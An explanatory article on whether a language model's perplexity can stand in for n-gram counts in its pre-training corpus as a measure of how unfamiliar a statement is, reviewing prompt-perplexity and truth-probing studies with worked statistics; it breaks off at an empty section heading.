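# N-gram frequency and perplexity as measures of how unfamiliar a statement is to a language model

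## The two measures and why they might agree

A language model is a program that gives a probability to every possible next token in a text. Tokens are words or parts of words. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text, the pre-training corpus, adjusting it to predict each next token as well as it can.

A language model may handle a fact correctly in its usual wording but fail when the same fact is worded unusually. To study this pattern, researchers need to measure how far a statement is from the text the model learned from, and they often use one of two measures. N-gram frequency is how often the statement's word sequences occur in the pre-training corpus. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities the model gives to the statement's tokens, and it is high when the statement is improbable. N-gram frequency is more direct, but most developers don't release their corpora,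 so researchers commonly report perplexity instead and treat high perplexity as a sign of low frequency. The case for doing so is partly mathematical, but it also depends on experimental evidence.

### What out-of-distribution means

A statement is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model when it is unlike the model's training data. The term comes from work on classifiers. In its strict sense, according to the survey *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), it covers data that belong to none of the classes in the training set, such as a photograph of a lorry for a program that has learned only cats and dogs. In a looser sense, it covers any data that differ from the training data in some way.

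Statements to a language model do not come in classes, so only the looser sense of out-of-distribution (OOD) applies, and it does not specify whether the oddity that matters is in a sentence's subject, spelling, word order or language. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) reports little consensus on a formal definition even for text classifiers. It proposes distinguishing background shift, which changes features irrelevant to the classifier's answer, as when film reviews give way to book reviews, from semantic shift, which changes relevant features, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for a meal voucher. For a language model, it makes most sense to treat OOD as a matter of degree, relative to the pre-training corpus. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that web-scale corpora are so broad and mixed that the boundary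 between inside and outside has become blurry.

The word "distribution" brings a further difficulty. It refers to the probability of every text that the process behind the corpus could have produced, and not only to the texts that it happened to produce. A simple abstraction in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the pre-training distribution as a mixture of $M$ sources:

$$P_{\text{pre}} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \alpha_j P_j$$

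Each $P_j$ is the distribution of one source, such as news or computer code, and $\alpha_j$ is that source's share of the mixture. Outsiders usually don't know the sources or their shares, so it is hard for them to say exactly what the mixture covers.

Searching the corpus would help, but it would not settle the matter, because a corpus is a finite sample. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) estimates the chance that the next word sequence drawn from part of a web corpus would be new, and tracks that chance as the sample grows. It concludes that many distributions in natural language hold a potentially unbounded amount of novelty. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, explain that even the entire web is too small to give good counts of whole sentences, because people invent new ones all the time. An ordinary sentence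 may therefore be missing from the corpus by chance.

Some researchers avoid these problems by training a model on a small, controlled corpus. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used machine-written children's stories, which presumably contain no typos. A model trained only on those stories has been exposed to essentially no typos, so a typo is clearly out-of-distribution (OOD) for it. For a model trained on a large part of the internet, how far a statement is out of distribution can only be estimated.

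### Counting word sequences

An n-gram is $n$ consecutive tokens or words. "The water of Walden Pond" contains four 2-grams ("the water", "water of" and so on) and three 3-grams. The n-gram count, $\text{cnt}(g)$, is the number of times the n-gram $g$ occurs verbatim in a corpus.

A statement contains many n-grams, and a researcher who wants to place it on a scale needs one number for all of them. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, needed such a number for a study of how well models separate true statements from false ones as the wording grows less familiar. They used 6-grams, looked up the count of each one in the statement, averaged the counts and took the logarithm of the average. For a statement $s$ with $m$ n-grams this gives the log-average n-gram count:

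$$\text{log-average count}(s) = \log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{cnt}(g_i)\right)$$

A higher score means that the statement's n-grams appear more often in the corpus. The formula extends older checks for contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data. Those checks detect only whether an n-gram appears in the corpus, while the formula also accounts for how often it appears.

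Long n-grams make the score very sensitive to small changes. A token in the middle of a sentence belongs to six 6-grams, so a single typo can reduce six counts to zero even though the sentence is still readable.

### Perplexity

A language model gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. By the chain rule of probability, the product of these conditional probabilities is the probability of the whole text. That product shrinks with every token, so a long text always looks less probable than a short one. For their text classifiers, the researchers in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* tried the raw probability of a sentence as a measure of OOD and found it highly sensitive to length. Perplexity corrects for this by taking the $N$th root, where $N$ is the number of tokens, and then inverting the result:

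$$\text{PPL}(w_1 \ldots w_N) = P(w_1 \ldots w_N)^{-1/N} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})\right)$$

The two forms are equal. In the second, each $\log P$ is a token's log-probability, and its negative is the token's surprisal. Perplexity is therefore the exponential of the average surprisal per token, and a lower value means the model gives the text a higher probability.

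If a model gives the four tokens of a statement the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.0625, their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. Perplexity can also be calculated from the surprisals. With logarithms to base 2, these are 1, 2, 1 and 4 bits. They average 2 bits, and raising 2 to that average again gives 4. Half of the total surprisal comes from the last token.

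A perplexity of 4 means the model predicted the text as well as if it had four equally likely options at every step. Jurafsky and Martin call perplexity a weighted average branching factor and illustrate it with a language of three colour words. If each word has probability 1/3, the perplexity of "red red red red blue" is 3. If red has probability 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each, the same text has a perplexity of 1.89. Three words are still possible at each step, but the perplexity is lower because the model gives red a high probability and four of the five words are red.

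### The argument for exchanging them

The link between the two measures is tightest in the oldest kind of language model, which has no neural network and consists of counts. An n-gram language model looks only at the last $n-1$ tokens and estimates the probability of the next one as a ratio:

$$P(w_i \mid w_{i-n+1} \ldots w_{i-1}) = \frac{\text{cnt}(w_{i-n+1} \ldots w_{i-1}\, w_i)}{\text{cnt}(w_{i-n+1} \ldots w_{i-1})}$$

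The n-gram probability of a token is the share of its context's occurrences in which that token comes next. Jurafsky and Martin calculate such probabilities from 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a system for finding restaurants in Berkeley. The word "I" occurs 2,533 times and "I want" 827 times, so the probability of "want" after "I" is 0.33. Multiplying such ratios gives the sentence "I want English food" a probability of 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, or about 0.000031. The first factor is the probability that a sentence begins with "I", and the last is the probability that it ends after "food". The perplexity, which is the fifth root of the inverse, is about 8 and therefore depends only on counts. Most of it is due to the 0.0011, since "want" occurs 927 times in the corpus and "English" follows it about once.

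In such a model, then, perplexity is a function of the counts. The reverse also holds, in a sense. Write $|D|$ for the number of tokens in the corpus and multiply out the ratios for a 6-gram, with the context growing by one token at a time:

$$\text{cnt}(w_1 \ldots w_6) = |D| \times P(w_1) \times P(w_2 \mid w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_6 \mid w_1 \ldots w_5)$$

If we estimate each token's probability given the tokens before it as a ratio of corpus counts, multiplying the six ratios for a 6-gram cancels each numerator with the next denominator. This leaves the count of the full 6-gram divided by the total number of tokens in the corpus. The log count of a 6-gram therefore equals a constant minus the summed surprisal of its six tokens, so a more frequent 6-gram has lower total surprisal.

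Developers train neural models to lower the average surprisal of the tokens in the corpus, which is equivalent to lowering the corpus's perplexity. Suppose a context occurs 100 times, 70 times with one continuation and 30 times with another. If the model gives the first continuation probability $p$ and the second $1-p$, the total surprisal is $-70\log p - 30\log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 0.7$. If the corpus is all that matters, the model does best on that context by reproducing the ratio of the counts. A continuation that is rare in the corpus should therefore end up with a low probability.

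Haller and colleagues argue that if a model fits its training data reasonably well, it should assign low likelihoods to what those data represent poorly. Conversely, according to the introductory guide *Language Models* (2023), perplexity should be lower the more similar the test text is to the training text, and it may approach 1, the lowest possible value, for text that a powerful model has memorised.

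I find no fault in this as an argument about tendencies.

It is still unclear how strong the tendency is. Haller and colleagues later measured a correlation of −0.69 between the two scores on one set of altered statements, so the scores can still disagree on many statements.

### Where the argument can fail

A count measures the joint frequency of a whole sequence, while perplexity is computed from conditional probabilities, which measure how predictable each token is given the earlier ones. The two can therefore rank sequences differently. In the restaurant sentences, "Chinese food" occurs only 82 times and "I want" occurs 827 times, but the second word of "Chinese food" is more predictable. The probability that "food" follows "Chinese" is 0.52, compared with 0.33 for "want" following "I".

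Rare fixed phrases are an extreme case. Suppose a 6-gram from an obscure legal formula occurs 40 times in a corpus, and its first five tokens never occur without the sixth. The count is tiny, but the last token has a probability of 1 given the first five. A common 6-gram might occur 40,000 times while its first five tokens occur 4 million times, which gives its last token a probability of 0.01. A statement full of set phrases on an obscure subject can therefore have both low counts and low perplexity.

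Such predictable contexts are common. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) took each token in a set of human-written documents and searched a separate corpus of 360 billion tokens for the longest stretch of text immediately before it that the corpus contained. For more than half of the tokens, the corpus had only one continuation of that stretch, and in 75% of those cases it was the one the human writer had used. Across all tokens, predictions were about as accurate when the stretch was rare in the corpus as when it was common, so rare text can still be predictable.

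Counts also require exact matches. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a corpus that contains "ruby" and "slippers" but happens not to contain "ruby slippers". A plain n-gram model gives the phrase probability zero, so any text that contains it has infinite perplexity. Builders of n-gram models therefore use smoothing, which moves some probability from sequences in the corpus to sequences it lacks. The simplest method, adding one to every count, is crude. In the restaurant data, it cuts the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26.

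A neural model needs no such repair, because it generalises. It can give "ruby slippers" a fair probability from what it has learned about other shoes and other colours. Its perplexity therefore cannot simply reflect n-gram counts. The more a model generalises, the more sentences it will give an unremarkable perplexity even though they have no matching n-grams.

Perplexity depends on the model as well as on the text. Jurafsky and Martin report results for three n-gram models trained on the same 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on the same 1.5 million words. Perplexity was 962 for the model that used no context, 170 for the one that used the previous word, and 109 for the one that used the previous two words. Comparisons across models also require identical vocabularies, because splitting words into different tokens changes $N$, the number of tokens by which the total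 surprisal is divided.

Fine-tuning, which is further training after pre-training, shifts the probabilities again. Nine of the ten models that Haller and colleagues examined had been tuned to follow instructions, so their perplexities reflect the tuning data as well as the pre-training corpus. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* used this effect deliberately, fine-tuning the small model GPT-2 on one dataset so that its perplexity would measure distance from that dataset.

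Context and length also affect perplexity. The first token of a statement has no preceding context to help predict it. Suppose its surprisal is 8 (in natural logarithms) and that of every later token is 2. A statement of 5 tokens then averages 3.2 and has a perplexity of about 25, while one of 50 tokens averages 2.12 and has a perplexity of about 8. Dividing by length thus removes the penalty on long texts but leaves them with an advantage. Repetition also lowers perplexity, since a phrase is easy to predict the second time, and the same researchers found that repetition easily fools language models used as detectors. Writing a statement out twice barely changes its log-average count.

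A high probability may not mean that a text is familiar. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, start from the finding that generative models can give out-of-distribution data a higher likelihood than their own training data. They hypothesize that this happens because the most likely outputs of a distribution need not be its typical ones. For example, if a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but that sequence occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts, and an ordinary run contains around ten tails. Similarly, a text with an exceptionally low perplexity may resemble nothing in the corpus.

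### An averaging problem

One source of disagreement is the formula for the log-average count, not the language model. The formula averages the counts and then takes the logarithm. Suppose statement A has ten 6-grams that each occur 1,000 times in the corpus. Statement B also has ten, of which nine never occur and one occurs a million times.

| Statement | Counts of its ten 6-grams | Log of the average count | Average of log(1 + count) |
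|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 each | ln 1,000 = 6.9 | 6.9 |
| B | nine of 0, one of 1,000,000 | ln 100,000 = 11.5 | 1.4 |

The largest counts dominate an ordinary average, and n-gram counts vary so widely that one stock phrase can outweigh everything else in a sentence. By this average, B is far better represented than A, although the corpus contains almost none of B. Taking the logarithm of each count before averaging (after adding 1, because the logarithm of zero is undefined) reverses the order.

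Perplexity averages logarithms, so it agrees with the last column. Nine unusual stretches in a sentence tend to raise its perplexity whatever the tenth is like. The two measures can therefore rank A and B in opposite orders because of arithmetic alone, even for a model that fits its corpus perfectly.

Mixed statements like B are realistic. Liu and colleagues measured, for each token in a text, the longest run of preceding tokens that also appears in their 360-billion-token corpus. The median length was six tokens, so at least half of the 6-grams in ordinary new text occur in a corpus of that size, but many do not.

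The formula is also undefined when every count is zero, because the average is then zero and zero has no logarithm. This is most likely to happen with short statements and statements with many typos, which are the furthest from the corpus and the most important for an OOD measure to place.

### How infini-gram finds the counts

Until recently, counting long n-grams in a modern corpus was impractical. The traditional method stores a table of every n-gram with its count, and the table grows almost exponentially with $n$. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, Liu and colleagues estimate that the table of 5-grams alone would take up 28 terabytes. Their search index, infini-gram, finds each count on request instead of storing a table.

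It relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with the string "aabaca". A suffix begins at each of its six positions, and in alphabetical order the suffixes are "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca" and "ca". Counting from 0, they start at positions 5, 0, 1, 3, 2 and 4, and this list is the suffix array. Suffixes that begin with the same letters are next to each other. The first four begin with "a", so "a" occurs four times in the string, and only one begins with "ac", so "ac" occurs once.

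For a corpus, the procedure is the same, with tokens in place of letters. The program finds the first and last entries that begin with the n-gram, and the distance between them gives the count. Because the list is sorted, the program can halve the search range at each step, so about forty steps are enough for a trillion entries. Counting an n-gram takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or frequent it is. The index needs 7 bytes per token, and one machine built it in about two days for RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens.

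Liu and colleagues also used n-grams of any length to build a language model that always uses the longest matching context. It gave the actual next token of human-written text a probability above one half in 47% of cases, against 29% for a model limited to 5-grams. Its successes only partly overlapped with those of the neural model Llama-2. Among the tokens to which Llama-2 gave very low probabilities, the count-based model still got more than 20% right, and about half when the corpus contained only one continuation. For the tokens it got right, exact search of a corpus found text that the neural model had rated as improbable.

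Counting n-grams by sorting a corpus's suffixes requires access to the text itself. Infini-gram covers the open corpora Dolma (3 trillion tokens), RedPajama, the Pile and C4. Dolma is the pre-training corpus of OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish their data. Of the four model families that Haller and colleagues studied, OLMo was the only one for which they could compare perplexity with counts from the training data. A researcher can look up a statement in Dolma and compare its count with the perplexity of a Llama model, but the count describes Dolma, and only Llama's developers can check how closely Dolma resembles Llama's training data.

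## Prompt wording: how perplexity came to stand in for counts

Perplexity became a common substitute for corpus counts through research on prompts, the texts people give a language model to make it perform a task. In 2022 two groups asked whether models perform better on text that resembles their training data. One group used corpus counts to measure this, while the other switched to perplexity after trying to count and finding almost no matches.

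### Counting numbers in the Pile

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) studied whether language models do arithmetic better with numbers that appear more often in their training data. A model that has really learned to multiply should be about as good at 23 × 18 as at 24 × 18, even though 24 is more common. The researchers tested three models from EleutherAI, a research group that had also published the models' training corpus, the Pile. They counted how often each whole number of fewer than seven digits appears in the Pile, then had the models add and multiply numbers below 100, usually after a few solved examples in the prompt.

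Their main measure is the performance gap:

$$\Delta = \text{Acc}(\text{most frequent } 10\%) - \text{Acc}(\text{least frequent } 10\%)$$

Acc is the average accuracy on questions that contain numbers from that tenth of the frequency ranking. With two solved examples in the prompt, the largest model, GPT-J-6B, got 25.5% of the multiplications right, and the gap was 69.2 percentage points. Ranking pairs of numbers by how often they occur within five words of each other raised the gap to 83.9 points. On addition problems, the model was right 80.6% of the time, and the gap for single numbers was 29.2 points. Even the "rare" numbers occur millions of times in the Pile.

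To test whether the model had memorised whole sums, Razeghi and colleagues removed the questions with frequent combinations of numbers. Accuracy on the rest still rose strongly with frequency. That doesn't establish that frequency is the cause, and in their preprint, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), they disclaim any causal conclusion and allow for confounders. For example, 10 and 20 are common in print and also easy to multiply by.

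This experiment does not use perplexity, and the preprint never mentions it. Haller and colleagues still cite Razeghi's group, along with the prompt study described next, as previous work that used perplexity as a proxy. They describe the arithmetic experiment correctly in their own literature review, so this looks like an imprecise citation. The arithmetic results support the idea that representation in the training data matters, but they are not a precedent for measuring it by perplexity.

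### Nine prompts out of 108

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) set the precedent in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*. They wanted to know why prompts that mean nearly the same thing give very different results. One of their tasks was AG News, in which a model sorts news articles by topic. OPT 175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, was right 40.9% of the time when asked "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% of the time when asked "What is the most accurate label for this news article?"

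Gonen and colleagues hypothesized that a prompt works better the more often it, or some variation of it, appears in the training data. They first tested this directly by searching OPT's training data, roughly 180 billion tokens, for exact copies of their 108 AG News prompts. They found only nine of the prompts, and counts could not rank the other 99 because all of them had a count of zero. They judged the data too sparse for any reliable analysis, so they used each prompt's perplexity as a stand-in for how often the prompt or something like it occurs in the corpus.

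Part of their case was practical, since training corpora are often not public and always take a lot of computation to search. They also argued that perplexity is better suited to the question. If "Which label best describes this article?" appears often in a model's training corpus, the model should assign fairly low perplexity to "What label best describes this news article?", even if that second sentence never appears there. The second sentence's exact count would be zero, however many near-copies the corpus contains.

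This is a good reason to prefer perplexity for predicting how a prompt will perform, but it also makes the proxy harder to check. If perplexity reflects near-variants as well as exact copies, it should disagree with exact counts fairly often, and a researcher can attribute any disagreement to variants the count missed. A fair test would also need some count of the variants.

Searching for whole prompts was also the strictest way to count. Averaging the counts of shorter n-grams, as Haller and colleagues later did with 6-grams, would probably have left fewer prompts with a count of zero. Infini-gram, which can run such searches with little compute, appeared only in 2024.

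### Making a hundred prompts from four

Gonen and colleagues needed many prompts for each task to study how perplexity relates to performance. They started with a few written by people, four for AG News. They then had GPT-3 paraphrase each one using seven different instructions, such as a request for a sentence similar to the original, which brought the AG News total to 23. Translating these prompts into other languages and back into English raised it to 108. The other tasks ended up with between 94 and 178 prompts. GPT-3 was not among the models tested, so no model was tested on its own paraphrases.

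They tested four models: OPT with 1.3 billion, 30 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the multilingual model Bloom with 176 billion. Each model was tested on seven classification tasks and two tasks in which it supplied a word, either a translation or an antonym. They measured performance by the log-probability the model gave to the correct label and, for classification, also by accuracy.

Gonen and colleagues calculated the perplexity of the whole input, not just the prompt, and averaged it over 1,000 examples. In a classification task, the input was the article or review, followed by the question and the list of possible answers. A model predicts each token from the ones before it, so the article's surprisal is the same whichever question follows, but the question's length still affects the overall perplexity. Suppose an article has 50 tokens with an average surprisal of 3 (in natural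 logarithms), and the text after it averages 2. If that text has 10 tokens, the perplexity of the whole is about 17. If it has 20, the perplexity is about 15, although the wording is no more predictable per token. To check whether length could explain their results, Gonen and colleagues repeated the analysis with prompt length in place of perplexity. The correlations were weak, and almost none was statistically significant.

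### How well perplexity predicted performance

A negative correlation supports the hypothesis, because it means that prompts with lower perplexity did better. These are the Pearson correlations for OPT 175B:

| Task | Perplexity and label score | Perplexity and accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | −0.63 | −0.77 | 57.5% |
| DBpedia (topics) | −0.50 | −0.51 | 46.7% |
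| Antonyms | −0.41 | not reported | not reported |
| Newspop (news topics) | −0.24 | −0.20 | 66.4% |
| Tweet Offensive | −0.19 | 0.18 | 51.3% |
| GLUE CoLA (grammaticality) | −0.15 | −0.04 | 47.7% |
| Emotion | −0.14 | −0.30 | 16.4% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.35 | 0.14 | 86.2% |

For word translation into nine languages, the correlations with label score lay between −0.44 and −0.48. The correlation with accuracy was strongest on AG News, where it was negative in all four models, from −0.44 in Bloom to −0.81 in the 30-billion-parameter OPT. On CoLA, perplexity gave almost no information about OPT 175B's accuracy. On IMDB, contrary to the prediction, OPT 175B tended to give the correct label more probability when the prompt was less expected. The other three models did not show this reversal, and their IMDB correlations with label score were between −0.11 and 0.04.

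Gonen and colleagues worried that a few garbled paraphrases might alone produce the correlation by having both high perplexity and poor results. Outside annotators marked the unreasonable prompts for AG News and word translation. Removing those prompts changed the correlation between perplexity and label score on AG News from −0.63 to −0.62.

Some of the translation prompts put quotation marks around the words, and these had both lower perplexity and better results than the others. Among the prompts with quotation marks, the correlations between perplexity and performance shrank to between −0.28 and −0.38. A quotation mark at the end of a prompt shows the model that a single word comes next, which could easily help it answer, however common the sentence is in the corpus. So at least some of the correlation may have more to do with clear formatting than with familiarity.

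They proposed a practical use, SPELL, which generates many prompts and keeps the few with the lowest perplexity. The three lowest-perplexity prompts beat the hand-written ones by an average of 1.8 percentage points in OPT 175B and 2.3 in Bloom. The results varied widely between datasets. On Newspop the gain was about 10 points in both models, but Bloom lost 12.5 points on AG News, even though lower perplexity went with higher accuracy across the full set of AG News prompts.

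On average, OPT 175B and Bloom shared 7.1 of their ten lowest-perplexity prompts for a classification task, but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate. The overlap in low-perplexity prompts is what one would expect if perplexity reflects how common a wording is in text generally, or if plain, well-formed questions are simply easy for both models to predict.

### The correlation nobody measured

By the end of 2022, there was evidence that counts predict performance in arithmetic and that perplexity predicts performance for many prompts. Neither group had measured the correlation between counts and perplexity. Gonen and colleagues assumed the two were correlated, and could hardly have tested this on AG News, where they had only nine non-zero counts.

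It is tempting to infer the missing correlation from the other two, but the inference is weak. Write $r_{ca}$ for the correlation of counts with accuracy and $r_{pa}$ for that of perplexity with accuracy. The correlation between counts and perplexity, $r_{cp}$, can then take any value in this range:

$$r_{ca}\,r_{pa} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{ca}^2)(1-r_{pa}^2)}$$

If counts of the same prompts had a correlation of 0.6 with accuracy, then even with the strong AG News result, $r_{pa} = -0.77$, $r_{cp}$ could be anywhere from −0.97 to 0.05. Perplexity could be an almost perfect stand-in for counts, or it could be unrelated to them and predict accuracy for other reasons. The actual results constrain $r_{cp}$ even less, because this range assumes that all three quantities describe the same texts. The two groups used different tasks, models and corpora, and one counted single numbers while the other scored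 whole prompts.

### Later tests of prompt perplexity

Later studies mostly examined how well perplexity predicts performance, rather than how it relates to the corpus. In *FAMICOM*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argued that perplexity fails to predict performance when tasks differ in difficulty. Two questions may be equally familiar to a model, but one may require a single remembered fact and the other several steps of reasoning. Their measure therefore divides familiarity by complexity. They estimate complexity by showing the model worked examples and then asking it how many steps a problem takes. The best-performing version measures familiarity as the average similarity of the model's internal representations of the 20 most surprising tokens in the prompt.

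They tested this on Mistral-7B with questions from 28 tasks, each preceded by solved examples from other tasks. The Spearman rank correlation with accuracy was 0.43 for familiarity alone, 0.70 for low complexity and 0.85 for the two combined. The 0.43 is for the token-similarity measure, not plain perplexity. There were roughly 100,000 pairings of questions and examples, but the p-values for the first two figures fit a sample of about fifty points. The correlations are therefore presumably between group averages, which usually correlate more strongly than individual cases.

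Plain perplexity worked better when the task stayed fixed and only its description varied. Across five datasets, Li and colleagues found that choosing prompts by SPELL raised Mistral's accuracy by 3.3 points over the original instructions, while their own measure raised it by 4.6. This fits their explanation, because rewording an instruction changes a task's difficulty much less than switching tasks does.

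Wang and Shi (2025) found the weakest link between perplexity and accuracy, in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*. They wrote 24,000 yes-or-no questions by filling 24 logical forms with everyday events. A typical question states that Jane is watching a show or John is reading a book, adds that Jane isn't watching a show, and asks whether it follows that John is reading. Across ten open models, higher perplexity went with lower accuracy on the questions whose correct answer was yes, but the correlation was only −0.09. The form of the argument also had a clear effect on performance, as did whether it concerned what may be or must be the case.

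Wang and Shi then replaced the everyday events with nonsense words and kept the logic the same. The new sentences were far from anything in the training data, and perplexity rose from about 10 to about 30. Yet for many logical forms, the models' confidence in the right answer hardly changed. Because unfamiliar words did little harm on this kind of problem, a weak correlation between perplexity and accuracy doesn't show that perplexity is a poor measure of unfamiliarity.

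Wang and Shi also list four reasons why a text may have low probability: it is out of context, ungrammatical, grammatical but odd in meaning, or reasonable but rare. Counts cannot separate the last three either, since all of them tend to produce n-grams that the corpus lacks. But when a common phrase appears out of context, its perplexity rises while its count stays high.

Research on prompts has since returned to frequency, in a simpler form. *Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. et al., 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite school mathematics problems with more common and rarer words, and kept 738 pairs that three annotators all judged to have the same meaning as the original. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.5% of the problems in common words and 63.6% of those in rare words, and two other models showed gaps of about 8 points. Frequency may not explain the whole gap, because the version in common words may also be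 closer to the original problem, which could have been in the models' training data.

Lu and colleagues took word frequencies from public resources, not from the models' own training data. They scored a sentence by the geometric mean of the frequencies of its words:

$$\text{sfreq}(x) = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K}\text{wfreq}(x_k)\right)^{1/K}$$

If each word's frequency is its share of a corpus, this score is exactly the inverse of perplexity under an n-gram model that uses no context. Scrambling a sentence's words therefore doesn't change its score. To bring the estimate closer to a particular model, they also propose having that model continue the texts in a dataset, then counting words in its output instead of in the corpus they cannot search.

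## True and false statements altered by typos, word order and translation

In 2025, Haller and colleagues studied why a language model can answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. The model might encode the fact well but fail to apply it, or the encoding itself might depend on familiar wording. They altered true and false statements to look less and less like ordinary text, and tested whether the model's internal state still separated the true ones from the false ones. They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar each statement was. As a side check, they measured how closely perplexity agreed with n-gram counts for OLMo, whose training corpus is public.

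Haller and colleagues released the paper as a preprint in October 2025. A month later, the computer science bibliography dblp listed no other version, so outside reviewers may not have checked the figures.

### Reading truth from a model's activations

Each layer of a language model turns every token in a statement into a long list of numbers, called activations. If these differ systematically between true and false statements, a small classifier, called a probe, can learn to tell the two apart. Haller and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on the activations of each statement's last token, the only one at which the model has processed the whole statement. The linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, while the non-linear probe is a small neural network. The researchers trained each probe on five sixths of the statements and tested it on the rest, rotating until they had tested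 it on every statement.

They also used P(True), which needs no probe because it puts the question to the model. After six worked examples, the prompt gives a statement and asks whether it is (A) correct or (B) incorrect. The score compares the probabilities the model gives to the two letters:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P(A)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

If the model gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.75.

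All three methods score each statement, and AUC is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On unaltered statements from the True-False dataset, which has simple claims about topics such as cities and animals, every method reached an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B.

Most earlier studies trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another. When such a probe fails, the model may still separate true from false in a way the probe hasn't learned. Haller and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by training new probes on every altered version of the data, more than 2,000 in all. If a probe trained on misspelt statements can't classify other misspelt statements, the misspellings have probably weakened the distinction between true and false in the model's activations.

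Haller and colleagues' choice of layer favours the unaltered statements. They tested up to six layers of each model, picked the one where the probe did best on the original statements, and used the same layer for the altered ones. If a model needs more layers to process a garbled sentence, the sentence's truth may be easier to detect in a later layer, and some of the measured decline would come from the choice of layer.

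### How they altered the statements

| Alteration | What it does | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | leaves the statement as it is | 1 |
| Typos | inserts, deletes or replaces 1 to 5 characters at random | 5 |
| Punctuation noise | adds a stray mark every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters | 5 |
| "Yoda speak" | reorders clauses, as in "Much to learn, you still have" | 1 |
| Negation | turns the statement into its denial | 1 |
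| Translation | puts the statement into French or Spanish by machine | 2 |

If each level of noise counts as a separate version, there are 15 versions of the dataset. Negation reverses a statement's truth value, while the other alterations are meant to preserve its meaning. That assumption is reasonable for punctuation but riskier for typos, since replacing one character can turn "Iran" into "Iraq". Five random typos in a short statement about a place may make the place's name unrecognisable, leaving readers unable to tell whether the statement is true.

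As noise increases, n-gram counts will probably drop steeply at first and then level off, while perplexity can keep rising with each new error. A statement of 12 tokens contains only seven 6-grams, so one typo near the middle can remove nearly all of its matches in the corpus, leaving few for the next four typos to remove. Punctuation has a similar effect. English tokens average roughly four characters, so a 6-gram covers about 24, and a punctuation mark every 20 characters will fall inside almost every 6-gram. The predicted pattern is an inference from how the measures work, but if it is right, a straight line will fit the relationship between them poorly, even when both rank the versions of a statement in nearly the same order.

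Yoda speak lowers n-gram counts less, because it keeps the same words and often leaves whole runs of them intact. Only the 6-grams that cross a break between clauses have to change, and a single common phrase that stays intact can keep the log-average count high.

### A correlation from twelve points

To compare n-gram frequency with perplexity, Haller and colleagues looked up the 6-grams of the True-False statements in Dolma, OLMo's pre-training corpus, and calculated their log-average counts. They calculated perplexity with OLMo 7B Instruct, then averaged each measure over all the statements in a version, so each version gave one data point. The correlation was −0.69 (10 degrees of freedom, p < 0.05). A negative correlation was expected because versions with higher counts should have lower perplexity.

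The degrees of freedom for a correlation are the number of points minus two, so there were twelve points, three fewer than the alterations would produce. Haller and colleagues don't list them. The original, the ten noisy versions and Yoda speak add up to twelve, so negation and translation may have been left out, but this is a guess. Leaving them out would matter because they are the alterations most likely to make the two measures disagree.

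Squaring the correlation gives 0.48, so a straight line through the points accounts for about 48% of the variance of one measure given the other. With so few points, the correlation itself is uncertain. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale so that the error is roughly the same everywhere:

$$\operatorname{artanh}(0.69) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{12-3}} = 0.848 \pm 0.653$$

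Converting back gives an approximate 95% interval from −0.91 to −0.19, so perplexity could be anything from an excellent substitute for counts (at −0.91) to a nearly useless one (at −0.19).

If both measures follow a normal distribution, a correlation of −0.69 means that when two versions are picked at random, the one with lower perplexity has the higher count about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The ends of the interval correspond to 56% and 86%.

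Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes twelve independent points. The versions with three and four typos per statement, for example, contain the same sentences with almost the same kind of damage. If both measures respond to typos, the five typo versions will fall along a line and add much less information than five unrelated alterations would. A correlation of −0.69 is significant at the 5% level only with nine or more independent points. With eight, the interval would run from −0.94 to 0.03. The twelve versions come from about three kinds of alteration, so they could well provide less information than eight independent points.

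The correlation of −0.69 may also understate the agreement. The argument for using one measure in place of the other links the log count to surprisal, which is the logarithm of perplexity, but Haller and colleagues compared the log count with average perplexity itself. Suppose six versions had perplexities of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320, and the log count fell by the same amount at each doubling. The log count would then predict perplexity exactly, but the Pearson correlation would be −0.91 because the points lie on a curve. Averaging raw perplexities also gives extra weight to a few very improbable statements. A rank correlation, or a correlation with average surprisal, would have been a better test.

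### Averages and single statements

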